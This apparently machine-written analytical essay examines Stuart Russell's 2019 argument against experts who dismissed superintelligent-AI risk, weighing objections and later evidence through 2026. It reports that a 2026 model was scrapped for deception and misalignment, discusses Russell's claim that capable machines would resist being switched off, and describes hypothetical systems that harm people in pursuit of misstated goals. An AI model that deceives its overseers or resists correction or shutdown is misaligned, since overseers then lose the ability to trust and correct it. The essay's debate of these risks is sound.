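# Stuart Russell's 2019 rebuttal of experts who dismissed the risk from superintelligent AI

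## The article and the argument it defends

In October 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell published an article in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* arguing against colleagues and commentators who saw no reason to worry about superintelligent AI. The online title was "Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong", and the print title was "It's Not Too Soon to Be Wary of AI". Superintelligent AI means a machine that is far better than humans at reaching goals in the real world. Human-level AI, a weaker notion, means a machine that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can.

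Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, where he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016. With Peter Norvig he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook used at more than 1,500 universities, so his opponents could not easily dismiss him as an outsider. He had also publicly changed his mind. The textbook's first edition, in 1995, ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" that reached no firm conclusion. By 2013 he thought the question was possibly the most important one facing humanity.

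He tells that story in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers that Viking published in the same month as the magazine article. The article adapts the book's sixth chapter, "The Not-So-Great AI Debate", but leaves out a good deal, including Russell's reply to people who say that nobody can control research. His counterexamples are the moratorium on gene splicing that biologists adopted in the 1970s and the later bans on altering the human germline. The article also omits his reply to people who would keep quiet about the risks for the sake of funding, and his discussion of proposals to seal the machine in a box, pair it with humans in teams, or merge with it.

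The magazine version also leaves out two softer passages from the book. In one, Russell allows that a reasonable objection to his view may exist and says only that he has yet to see one. In the other, he finds "useful clues" in what two of his opponents say. The magazine version is harsher as a result, and anyone who reads only that version will think him less willing to learn from his critics than he was.

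### The quarrel of 2014 to 2019

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the case for taking the risk seriously in *Superintelligence* (2014). In April of that year, Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published an article in the Huffington Post saying that success in AI could be the biggest event in human history. Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and Bill Gates of Microsoft all warned the public about advanced AI in this period, and newspapers covered them extensively.

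Critics soon pushed back. In 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse. A year later, advisers to the British prime minister, David Cameron, told Russell they feared a repeat of the European fight over genetically modified crops, which in their view had led to premature and overly strict rules. Russell thought their concern had some merit. He describes a debate splitting into two increasingly entrenched camps, one that denied the risks and another that thought nothing could be done about them. His account is not neutral, since he took part in the dispute.

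### The standard model and the misstated objective

Behind the rebuttal stands a positive argument, which the article compresses into its first paragraph and the book spells out. It starts from the way engineers build AI. They define an objective, and the machine looks for actions that achieve it. Russell calls this the standard model. In a route planner the objective is a cost to keep low. In reinforcement learning, where a machine learns by trial and error, it is a reward to pile up. The designer writes down a reward R, and the machine searches for the way of acting that makes the expected value of

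R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

as large as possible. The subscripts count steps in time, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Whatever the designer left out of R has no influence on the result, except where it happens to help or hinder R. Control engineers, economists and statisticians work in much the same way, as Russell notes, so the scheme is no quirk of AI.

Russell next argues that people cannot write down R completely and correctly. They can for a game of Go, because the rules determine who has won. Outside the game, people care about nearly everything, including things so obvious that nobody would think to mention them. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave this warning in 1960, after watching a checkers program learn to beat its author. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then found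 that this included his food and his family. In *If We Succeed* (2022), a restatement of the case written for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he says there is very little chance of specifying human objectives so well that a more capable machine's pursuit of them is *guaranteed* to turn out well for people. This wording allows that a flawed objective may do no damage on a given occasion.

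The flaw matters more as the machine becomes more capable. A weak machine with a bad objective does little harm because it can do little at all. A more capable machine has more options, so its best attainable score on R can only rise. Nothing protects the things that R omits, and the search will tend to sacrifice them where they take up time, material or space that could raise the score. Where they don't, extra capability need not harm them. Greater capability therefore has a strong tendency to increase harm, but does not always do so. Russell writes in the book that the machine will "often" push the forgotten thing to an extreme value.

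His example of a self-driving car shows all of this on a small scale. A passenger says, "Take me to the airport as fast as possible." If the airport is 30 miles away, the trip takes 30 minutes at 60 miles an hour and 10 minutes at 180, the speed Russell imagines. A car that only minimizes travel time will choose 180, because its objective doesn't include the passenger's safety or traffic laws. The same bad instruction is less dangerous in a less powerful car. An old car that cannot exceed 70 arrives after about 26 minutes, and the worst likely result is a speeding ticket.

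The passenger can try again and add that the car must keep to the speed limit. In Russell's telling, it then accelerates and brakes as hard as it can, swerves through the traffic and perhaps pushes other cars aside. After more conditions are added, the car drives roughly as a skilled person in a bit of a hurry would. This patching works for driving because the effects are local, the car is not very intelligent, and engineers can find most faults in simulators or with a professional driver ready to take over. Russell argues that a superintelligent system with global reach could not be tested this way and that there would be no second attempt. He imagines one system that must cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumors to run its trials, and another that deacidifies the oceans through a reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air.

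Some steps in the argument are better supported than others. The claim that engineers worked within the standard model was a fair description of the field in 2019, and it is hard to deny that a hand-written objective for the whole world would have gaps. The argument depends much more on the step from cars to systems that allow no second attempt, which has much less support. This step assumes either that a machine will acquire global reach before its makers have found the faults on a smaller scale, or that it will resist correction by then. Russell does argue that it would resist, in his reply to people who would simply switch the machine off, and much of his case depends on that reply.

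Russell has not softened his position since. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests had shown it to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned, meaning that it did not behave as people wanted. Russell commented in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, "I think it's about time." According to a Ukrainian report of the same interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he said a machine in perfect alignment with human goals was unattainable. He also regretted having brought the term into use in 2014, because it makes people think such a machine is the only solution. OpenAI was still able to catch the fault before release, however, and Russell expects such opportunities to run out as machines grow more powerful.

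### The social-media example

Russell gives the algorithms that choose what people see on social media as an example of a misstated objective already at work. Their objective, he says, is typically to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. An algorithm can raise it by learning what the user likes or by changing the user. People with more predictable tastes are easier to supply with items they will click on, and Russell says that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. An algorithm that learns from billions of clicks could therefore come to select items that make people more extreme, without planning to or having any notion that human beings exist. In the article, Russell writes of "disastrous consequences for democratic systems". In the book, he goes further, citing a resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union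 and NATO.

The article cites no study for any of this, and research available soon afterward did not support it. The blogger Scott Alexander, who admired the book, objected to this part of it in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* in January 2020. He cited a study in which social media use did not increase support for right-wing populism, and in which people who used online media more seemed, if anything, less inclined to it. He also cited studies which found that YouTube's recommendations did not naturally radicalize viewers and might even do the reverse. He cautioned that correlations are poor evidence of cause, and that the YouTube studies covered only the algorithm then in use, while some people held that earlier versions had been much worse.

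These findings bear on whether social media made people more extreme, but they do not rule out Russell's mechanism. Clicks alone could not confirm it either, because an algorithm that only found people who were already extreme and showed them what they wanted would get the same clicks. The example is a good illustration of how a simple program with a narrow objective might do damage at scale. Russell states as fact that such damage has happened, but the example is weak evidence for that. The airport car example makes the same logical point without relying on a theory about the decline of democracy.

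### What the article sets out to show

Russell's positive argument is that if AI research reaches its goal and keeps the standard model, the result could well be catastrophic. He does not say that catastrophe is certain or near. In the book he calls success within the next few years "quite unlikely", and in 2022 he still denied that the field was close to general-purpose AI, his term for systems that can quickly learn to do well at any task people do well. The article calls the risks "neither minimal nor insuperable".

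Russell's article targets any argument that the risk from superintelligent AI is not worth attention. He ends by charging that the skeptics have failed to explain why such systems will *necessarily* remain under human control. That is a high standard. Someone might think control very likely, and think that money spent on the risk would do more good elsewhere, without being able to prove that control is certain. Russell offers little response to that position. His demand seems fair against those who hold that there is nothing to discuss, since they want everyone else to stop examining the risk.

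Before he turns to the serious opponents, Russell lists three arguments that he says "hardly merit refutation". In the book he describes the people who made them as well-known AI researchers, but he names nobody, so readers cannot check whether he has stated the arguments fairly. He does not answer the arguments in the article, and he gives each a line or two in the book.

One argument Russell rebuts is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, so superhuman AI is no cause for worry. The argument fails because "superhuman" refers to a single skill in the premise and to general ability in the conclusion. A calculator cannot form a plan or act on one. Russell's book also rebuts a similar argument that AI need not be proven safe because horses are stronger than people and nobody tries to prove them safe.

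Another argument is inductive: machines have never killed millions of people, so they never will. Russell replies that there is a first time for everything, but this is true of any event, so it shows only that such a disaster is not ruled out. A better reply is that superintelligent machines have never existed, so the record is poor evidence of whether they would kill millions.

The last argument is that no physical quantity can be infinite, so intelligence is finite and worries about superintelligence are overblown. But a machine with finite intelligence could still be a problem if it were sufficiently more capable than people. Russell adds that physics permits computers billions of times more powerful than the human brain. This is a little careless, because raw computing power is not the same as intelligence, and he has just made the same point about arithmetic in answering the argument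 about calculators. He didn't need the claim, because the argument about infinity fails even without it.

The dismissals Russell takes seriously fall into three groups. The first holds that superhuman AI is impossible or meaningless. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, thinks that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning, and the expert panel of AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford, wrote in 2016 that superhuman robots are probably not even possible. The second group says that the danger is too remote to worry about, or that those who raise it are ignorant of the technology or blind to its benefits. Russell's examples are the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, and Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI. The third group trusts that machines would stay under control because people could always switch them off, because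 a culture of safety would ensure it, or because machines would have no harmful goals unless someone gave them some. Its best-known members are the psychologist Steven Pinker, the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun and the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

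## The claim that superhuman AI is impossible or meaningless

Russell's reply to the claim that superhuman AI is impossible responds to a sentence in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, the first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). A panel of seventeen experts published the report in September 2016. In the overview, the panel contrasted the AI of films and novels with the AI already in daily use, and wrote that outside the movies there is "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably ..."

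The panel's task was to work out how AI might change a typical North American city by 2030, not to study the limits of machine intelligence. It looked at eight areas of city life, including transportation, health care, education and policing. Military uses were outside its remit. Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin chaired the panel, which included AI researchers from universities and companies as well as scholars of law, political science and economics. Rodney Brooks and Oren Etzioni were members, and Russell answers each of them on other points elsewhere in his article.

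### What the panel wrote and how Russell read it

Russell writes that, to his knowledge, serious AI researchers had never before publicly claimed that human-level or superhuman AI is impossible. He compares the claim to leading cancer biologists announcing that they have always known there will never be a cure. He says the report contains no arguments or evidence, and asks what evidence there could be that "no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain." He attributes the sentence to tribalism.

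Russell has a good case that the panel gave no argument for the words "probably even possible", either in the overview, where they appear, or in the section that defines AI. The closest it came was to observe that AI systems were specialized, that each application took years of research and its own careful construction, and that none of the approaches it considered amounted to a general-purpose AI. In 2016 that was a sensible reason to expect no superhuman robots soon, but it has no bearing on whether anyone could ever build them.

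The panel's own account of intelligence even counts against the claim that superhuman AI is impossible. AI100 adopted the computer scientist Nils Nilsson's definition of intelligence as the quality that lets something function appropriately and with foresight in its environment. On this view, thermostats, Go programs, animals and people all fall on one multidimensional spectrum. A calculator differs from a human brain in "scale, speed, degree of autonomy, and generality", not in kind. The panel added that its spectrum "grants no special status to the human brain." If the brain is one point among others, the panel should have explained why engineers could not surpass it. Russell doesn't mention this passage, though it could have strengthened his rebuttal.

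Russell leaves his own argument as a rhetorical question, but the reasoning is easy to fill in. The brain is a physical object, so matter can be arranged to produce human intelligence. Evolution found that arrangement under tight limits: a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, the adult brain runs on roughly 20 watts, and nerve signals travel far more slowly than signals in a chip. It would be a strange coincidence if the best intelligence evolution produced under those limits were also the best that physics allows.

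The argument works, but it shows only that physics permits superhuman robots, and physics permits many things that nobody will ever build. Someone who calls such robots impossible may mean that engineers will never find the design or never be able to afford it, and the point about atoms doesn't address either objection. Russell answers that we cannot insure against a catastrophe "simply by betting against human ingenuity." This is a good reason to prepare in case engineers succeed, but it doesn't establish how likely they are to succeed. David Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute who reviewed *Human Compatible* in *Nature* in October 2019, was not persuaded that a second intelligent species would ever arrive.

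Russell also paraphrases the panel carelessly. He drops its "probably" and reports a flat claim of impossibility. He adds "human-level" AI, which the panel's sentence does not mention, and changes robots to AI in general. The last change is the easiest to forgive, since the paragraph is about frightening portrayals of AI and "robots" seems to stand loosely for thinking machines. Still, the panel worried a lot about the price and reliability of mechanical parts, so a reader could take its doubt to be about machines with bodies. Dropping "probably" does the most damage to Russell's comparison with cancer, because a biologist who thinks a cure is probably impossible is being pessimistic and has not deceived anyone.

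The panel was more careful in its executive summary. It found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" and thought that machines with long-term goals of their own were unlikely in the near future. In a 2016 e-mail, Russell accepted that there was no imminent threat, but not that there was no long-term risk. In his 2019 article he quoted only the sentence that went further than the summary.

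By then Grosz and Stone, the chairs of the project's standing committee and its panel, had described the report in milder terms in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018). They explained that the panel had concentrated on specialized technologies instead of "deliberating about generalized intelligence", which they called "much further from realization." The panel had deliberately given little weight to positions it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic. They wrote that a general-purpose AI that could make any device more intelligent "remains science fiction", and they warned against assuming that software able to drive a car should also be able to fold laundry. People see the two tasks as products of the same intelligence, but at the time they required quite different algorithms.

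These claims concern how far off general intelligence is and do not imply that it is unattainable. Russell was right that the panel had not argued for its sentence, but he was wrong to treat it as a considered position. A fairer complaint would be that seventeen experts used half a sentence to dismiss a question they had chosen not to study.

### AI100 in 2021 and 2026

AI100 later widened its questions. According to the preface of its *2021 Study Panel Report*, criticism and other feedback on the first report led to two workshops in 2019 that were meant to bring in more disciplines. The second panel then worked through a list of standing questions, including one about the prospects for more general AI.

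The third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, appeared on November 10, 2026. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired its panel of twelve, which included Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author on the textbook. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Wooldridge as saying that "powerful general purpose AI tools" had gone since 2021 from speculation to an everyday reality for millions of people. The first panel had found no general-purpose AI anywhere, and its chair still called it science fiction in 2018. A general-purpose tool is not the same as human-level AI, since it can attempt a wide range of tasks and do many of them badly. But the existence of such tools removes the only support the first panel offered for its doubts, which was that AI systems were specialized.

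*AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists twelve takeaways, one of which reads almost like a reply to the 2016 report: "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging." This is not clearly a retraction, because the panel does not name the risks in that takeaway, and the dangers it names in others include cyberattacks, military AI and faked recordings. The panel comes closest to Russell's subject on cybersecurity, where it considers harm that powerful AI systems might cause as well as harm done by people who abuse them. None of the twelve takeaways says that superintelligent AI is possible or repeats the claim that it probably isn't.

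The panel's takeaway about scaling might encourage a skeptic. Scaling means building AI systems with ever more computing power and data. The panel credits it with the main advances of the previous five years but finds that it is running into limits. As Constantin reports, new high-quality data is getting scarce, and the computing needed for the most advanced models costs too much. The panel expects further progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models, and letting models spend more time reasoning before they answer.

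A limit on scaling would be an obstacle on one route to superhuman AI. To show that superhuman AI is impossible, a skeptic would have to show that the other routes also fall short, and the panel expects developers to turn to them. The panel also calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented. Smith reports its last takeaway, that few people had predicted where AI would be by 2026 and that the next five years should be just as surprising if the pace holds.

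### Kelly's many dimensions

Kevin Kelly wrote in "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" (2017) that "intelligence is not a single dimension, so 'smarter than humans' is a meaningless concept." If he is right, there is no point in asking whether superhuman AI is possible, because the term doesn't describe anything.

Russell accepts the premise that people cannot be strictly ranked by intelligence, since one person may have more spatial intelligence than another but less social intelligence. He considers machines even harder to rank, and thinks it quite meaningless to compare the "intelligence" of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, with that of Google's search engine.

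Russell's first answer is that a machine could exceed people on every relevant dimension at once, which is enough to defeat Kelly's inference. Kelly may well be right that no fair formula reduces a list of abilities to one number. But if the machine scores higher than a person on every ability, it comes out ahead under any set of positive weights. Similarly, one box can be bigger than another even though boxes have length, width and height. The result depends on the weights only when each side leads on some ability. Some comparisons then have no clear answer, but this doesn't make all of them meaningless.

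Kelly could respond that the list of abilities is very long and that no machine will ever be best at all of them. Russell concedes that his first answer makes a "rather strong assumption", but says he doesn't need it. His second answer is that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees and "smarter than a chimpanzee" means nothing. Russell writes that this would be "cold comfort" to animals that survive only because people allow it.

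Russell's claim about chimpanzee memory is weaker than it looks. It rests on a task in which numerals flash briefly on a screen, and Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported in 2010 that people who practiced the task could match the best chimpanzee. Russell does say "probably", and his point doesn't depend on this example. He needs only one mental ability in which a species that humans dominate does better than people, and squirrels' memory for where they hid their nuts would serve equally well.

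Russell's chimpanzee example rightly shifts attention from whether one mind ranks above another to what happens when their aims conflict. In a conflict, abilities such as planning, making tools and coordinating with others matter far more than a good memory for digits. A machine could therefore be worse than people at many things and still have the upper hand, even if Kelly is entirely right that intelligence has many dimensions.

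The chimpanzee example is less helpful for explaining how one species gains power over another. An unarmed person alone in a forest does not have power over the chimpanzees there. People gained their power over other animals through language, cooperation and tools that accumulated over many generations, and they had brains much like today's for tens of thousands of years before they had rifles or bulldozers. The example therefore shows that a difference in intelligence can grow into a difference in power, but not that it must or how quickly.

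Kelly raised a version of this point himself. His essay contains four further arguments, none of which Russell's article addresses directly: that neither human minds nor AIs are general-purpose, that cost will limit the reproduction of human thinking in another medium, that intelligence has limits, and that it is only one factor in progress. The argument that intelligence has limits fails for the same reason as the argument from infinity, because a finite machine could still far surpass people. The argument about cost applies to machines that think as humans do, and superhuman AI need not. The argument that progress depends on more than intelligence is harder to dismiss, because curing a disease requires experiments as well as thought, and experiments take time. At the end of his article, Russell charges that the skeptics "have not even tried" to explain why superintelligent AI will never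 be developed, which is unfair to Kelly because his essay did attempt an explanation.

### Power before intelligence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed this side of the argument much further in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They too doubt that intelligence is like a ladder, with people on one rung and superintelligent AI on a higher one. They argue that we should be concerned about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence.

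Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human power has grown enormously over thousands of years because of technology, while human biology has changed little. They see AI as one more technology that people can use, so they consider it misleading to compare an AI system with an unaided person rather than with a group of people who have AI tools of their own. They also doubt that performance much better than humans' is possible in many important tasks. They consider chess unusual because human limitations are so severe there. In predicting elections, by contrast, much of the error comes from chance, which no amount of intelligence would remove. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting such events, especially people working in teams, or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

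This argument is better than Kelly's because it could be shown to be false. It also avoids the chimpanzee reply, since Narayanan and Kapoor agree that power determines who is at whose mercy, but deny that a more intelligent machine automatically gets power.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument only partly works as an objection to Russell. He defines superintelligent AI by what it can achieve in the real world, not by its score on an intelligence test, and that is close to what they call power. They therefore haven't shown that he is worried about the wrong thing, though they have shown that he skips a step. Someone who argues from better reasoning to greater power has to explain how a system would acquire money, equipment or influence, and why people with similar systems could not stop it. Their own argument has a similar gap, because people gain from having AI on their side only while it does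 what they want, and the two camps disagree about whether capable machines would stay under control.

### Abilities in late 2026

When Russell and Kelly wrote, both had to argue largely from hypothetical machines. By the end of 2026, their claims could be compared with actual results, which were very uneven.

According to another of the 2026 panel's takeaways in Smith, AI is already transforming software development, the creative industries and mathematics. Mathematics is one of the fields people had believed to be beyond AI's reach, so this is strong evidence against the claim that machines cannot contribute to demanding intellectual work. It is weaker evidence that machines can surpass people, because it also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people become more capable by using a new tool.

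Results on ordinary paid work give a different impression. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is judged at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic reported in November 2026, in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2", that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, so a client would have done better to hire the professional on well over half the projects. But 41.3% is more than sixteen times the 2.5% that the best agent scored when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025.

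Robotics remains AI's weakest area, which partly supports the 2016 panel. In "Can language models drive a humanoid robot?" (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models steer a simulated humanoid through ten tasks. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, which is not superhuman, even though nothing in the simulation wears out or breaks. But a single model attempted ten different physical tasks without having been built for any of them. Grosz and Stone had used driving and laundry to explain why that kind of generality was still out of reach.

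This evidence supports Kelly's premise. A single number for the intelligence of these systems would hide the most important fact about them, that they are transforming mathematics yet fall short of a professional on most freelance projects. The evidence supports his conclusion less well, because each test compares machines with people, or with a fixed standard of success, on a definite task, and these comparisons are plainly meaningful. Since machines lead on some abilities and trail on others, nobody can yet call them smarter than humans in the strict sense of Russell's first answer.

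The second answer, about who would be at whose mercy, is harder to check against such figures. Freelance projects and robot tasks measure how well a machine does what people ask, not how it would fare if its aims conflicted with theirs. A machine could trail people on most of the list and still prevail over them, as people do over chimpanzees. The uneven scores of 2026 are therefore good evidence that AI was not yet superhuman across the board, but they give little reason to think it never could be.

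## The claims that it is too far off and that warnings come from ignorance

Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain and the online-course company Coursera, once compared worrying about superintelligent AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. On this view, superhuman AI may be possible, but it is so far off that nobody needs to work on the problem yet. The AI100 panel went further and came close to calling it impossible.

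Russell replies that if astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, fifty years after he was writing, nobody would wait until 2068 to act, because nobody could know in advance how long a defense would take to build. He also objects to the implication in Ng's comparison that people are unlikely even to try to build superintelligent AI, since they were already putting huge resources into making AI more capable. He thinks a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat there.

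The asteroid is an easier case than AI because the collision is certain, its date is known, and astronomers can measure the asteroid's mass and path. The example shows that a distant danger can call for work now, which is enough to rebut Ng's remark. Whether AI deserves an emergency program also depends on how likely the danger is, which the example doesn't establish.

### When to start

When to start preparing depends on when the machines will arrive and how long preparation takes. If they arrive in T years and preparation takes P years, work must begin within T − P years. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) made the same point five years before Russell's article. It predicted that human-level machines would arrive later than most AI scientists expected, but argued that research should begin because it would take several decades.

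Nobody knows T or P, but that uncertainty is not a reason to wait. Suppose arrival is equally likely in 20, 40 or 60 years, preparation is equally likely to take 10, 30 or 50 years, and the two are independent. That gives nine equally likely cases.

| Arrival | Time available if work starts now | Too late if preparation takes | Time available if work starts in 20 years | Too late if preparation takes |
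|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 20 years | 30 or 50 years | none | 10, 30 or 50 years |
| 40 years | 40 years | 50 years | 20 years | 30 or 50 years |
| 60 years | 60 years | (never too late) | 40 years | 50 years |

Starting now is too late in 3 of the 9 cases, and starting in 20 years is too late in 6. On average, the machines arrive in 40 years and preparation takes 30, so someone who looked only at the averages would think there were ten years to spare. Most of the danger comes from cases in which the machines arrive early or preparation takes unusually long.

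The best reply on Ng's side is that early work may be wasted. Nobody in 2019 knew what a superintelligent system would look like, and engineers who design safeguards for the wrong machine may have to start again. In the same nine cases, if 60% of the work done in the first 20 years keeps its value, those years count as 12, and starting now is still too late in only 3 cases. If only 40% keeps its value, they count as 8, and starting now is too late in 6 cases, no better than waiting. The jump from 3 to 6 is this sharp because the cases use round numbers, but the reply could succeed if most early work were useless.

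Some early safety research did prove useful. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues published a way to train a system from people's judgments about which of two behaviors they preferred, and tested it on video games and simulated robots. Developers later used the method to train chatbots, which are very different from the games and robots in the 2017 tests. Other research of the period dealt with idealized agents and has had much less influence on the systems companies built. This mixed record supports a modest early effort spread over several approaches, but it would have been a poor argument in 2019 for an emergency program like one to stop an approaching asteroid.

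In 2020, Oren Etzioni made a more careful case for waiting. He proposed watching for "canaries", developments that would warn of human-level AI as canaries once warned miners of gas. The forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* lists them as programs that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Etzioni thought there would be ample time to design safeguards after one of these appeared. His argument assumes that designing them would take less time than the period between the warning and the arrival of human-level AI, but he had no measurement of either.

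Etzioni's canaries have also proved hard to interpret. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, but only within mapped areas, so people can disagree about whether that milestone has been reached. Etzioni considered the full Turing test useless as a warning because it would come too late. Yet Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that people in five-minute conversations took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a persona. Human-level AI had not arrived by then.

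### What the experts expected

Etzioni had earlier tried to settle the question of timing by asking researchers. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that in March 2016 the scientific society AAAI sent an anonymous question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, members honored for long and significant contributions to AI. Etzioni gave Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we will achieve" it. Of the 80 who answered, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never.

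Etzioni called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat. Russell had taken part in the survey and had chosen "more than 25 years". He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, protested that Etzioni had in effect read this answer as "never mind". They pointed out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the survey had not asked about danger, and that the headline could equally have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligent AI was inevitable. They added that, by Etzioni's logic, people should ignore climate change as well.

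They were right about this. The question was also flawed because respondents had to choose a date without giving a probability. A fellow who saw a 30% chance of superintelligence within 25 years would still have chosen "more than 25 years", though few people would ignore a 30% chance of a catastrophe.

Dafoe and Russell's own evidence was thin, however. They cited Bostrom's survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, but only 29 had replied. More than half of those 29 saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity. In his November 2016 reply, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that claims about risk should rest on data and that he had supplied some, though his data covered only when superintelligence might arrive.

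Russell's own forecast was close to that of the people he was arguing with. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), he wrote that there were "probably decades" in which to plan. He also warned against trusting confident experts. On September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. This example is selective, since experts have also promised fusion power for decades without delivering it. Even after Szilard's idea, nine years passed before anyone ran a reactor.

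Expected dates have moved closer since 2016. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. The researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey. That date still agrees with Russell's "more than 25 years". Heads of AI companies gave much earlier dates. Glenn Lockwood, who collects such predictions, records that Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke of superintelligence "as early as 2026", while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected human-level AI to begin emerging between 2030 and 2035. Fortune (2025) reported that many academics saw the companies' predictions as marketing.

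The nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has warned about superintelligent AI since long before the current boom. In *The Problem* (2024, updated December 2025), its researchers would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. In November 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, described two schools of thought in *Contra Scott on SURA* (vitalik.eth, 2026). One expects a technological revolution on the scale of the industrial one, with plenty left for people to do, and the other thinks AI able to destroy the world may be less than three years away. He considered anyone with more than medium confidence about the future "totally crazy".

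In February 2026, Ng still said that AI able to do any intellectual task a human can was decades away, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*. That was the consensus in 2016, but many well-informed people now disagree. He may be right, but if preparation also takes decades, it would have to start now even on his forecast.

Ng's confidence depends more on probability than on dates. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, in a December 2023 statement to a US Senate forum, he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a century at roughly one in 10 million. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 800 lives, which might justify a small research program and little more. At a 10% chance, the expected loss is 800 million. Arguing about when to start cannot settle a disagreement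 this large, and the Mars comparison gives no reason to choose the lower probability.

### Ignorance and Luddism

Other critics focused more on the people who warned of the danger than on the danger itself. *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), on the blog Marginal Revolution, pointed out that Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates were not AI researchers, and cited Etzioni for an expert's view. When Musk and Mark Zuckerberg quarreled publicly in 2017, the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos said that many people had tried to "educate" Musk, according to *The Fearless Side of the Great Debate* (2017).

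Etzioni attributed the fear of AI to ignorance. He wrote that people had feared every new technology since weavers threw their shoes into the mechanical looms, and that "our fearful minds fill in the details" when they don't know what a technology will do to them. Russell takes this as a charge of Luddism and calls it a classic ad hominem argument. He adds that the people who raised concerns were not ignorant. Hawking understood scientific reasoning, Musk had invested in and supervised AI projects, and Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky all knew a great deal about the machines that concerned them. These examples refute the claim that only ignorant people worry, but they are weaker evidence that the worry is justified, since other eminent researchers were not worried.

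Etzioni also made an argument about what AI could actually do. In an article excerpted in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he noted that programs could not pass science tests for fourth-graders. That was good evidence about AI in 2014, but it soon went out of date. In September 2019 the Allen Institute for AI, which Etzioni led, announced that its program Aristo had answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions on an eighth-grade science test.

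By 2026 it had become hard to accuse the people giving warnings of ignorance, because many of them had built the systems. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano, whose training method the chatbot makers had adopted, saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

### The benefits, and the example of nuclear power

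Etzioni also complained that gloomy predictions "often fail to consider the potential benefits of AI", such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Zuckerberg went further and said that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars and better diagnoses. Russell replies that nuclear engineers who study meltdowns are not against electricity. He adds that without the benefits nobody would be building AI and there would be no risk to discuss, and that there will be no benefits unless people deal with the risks.

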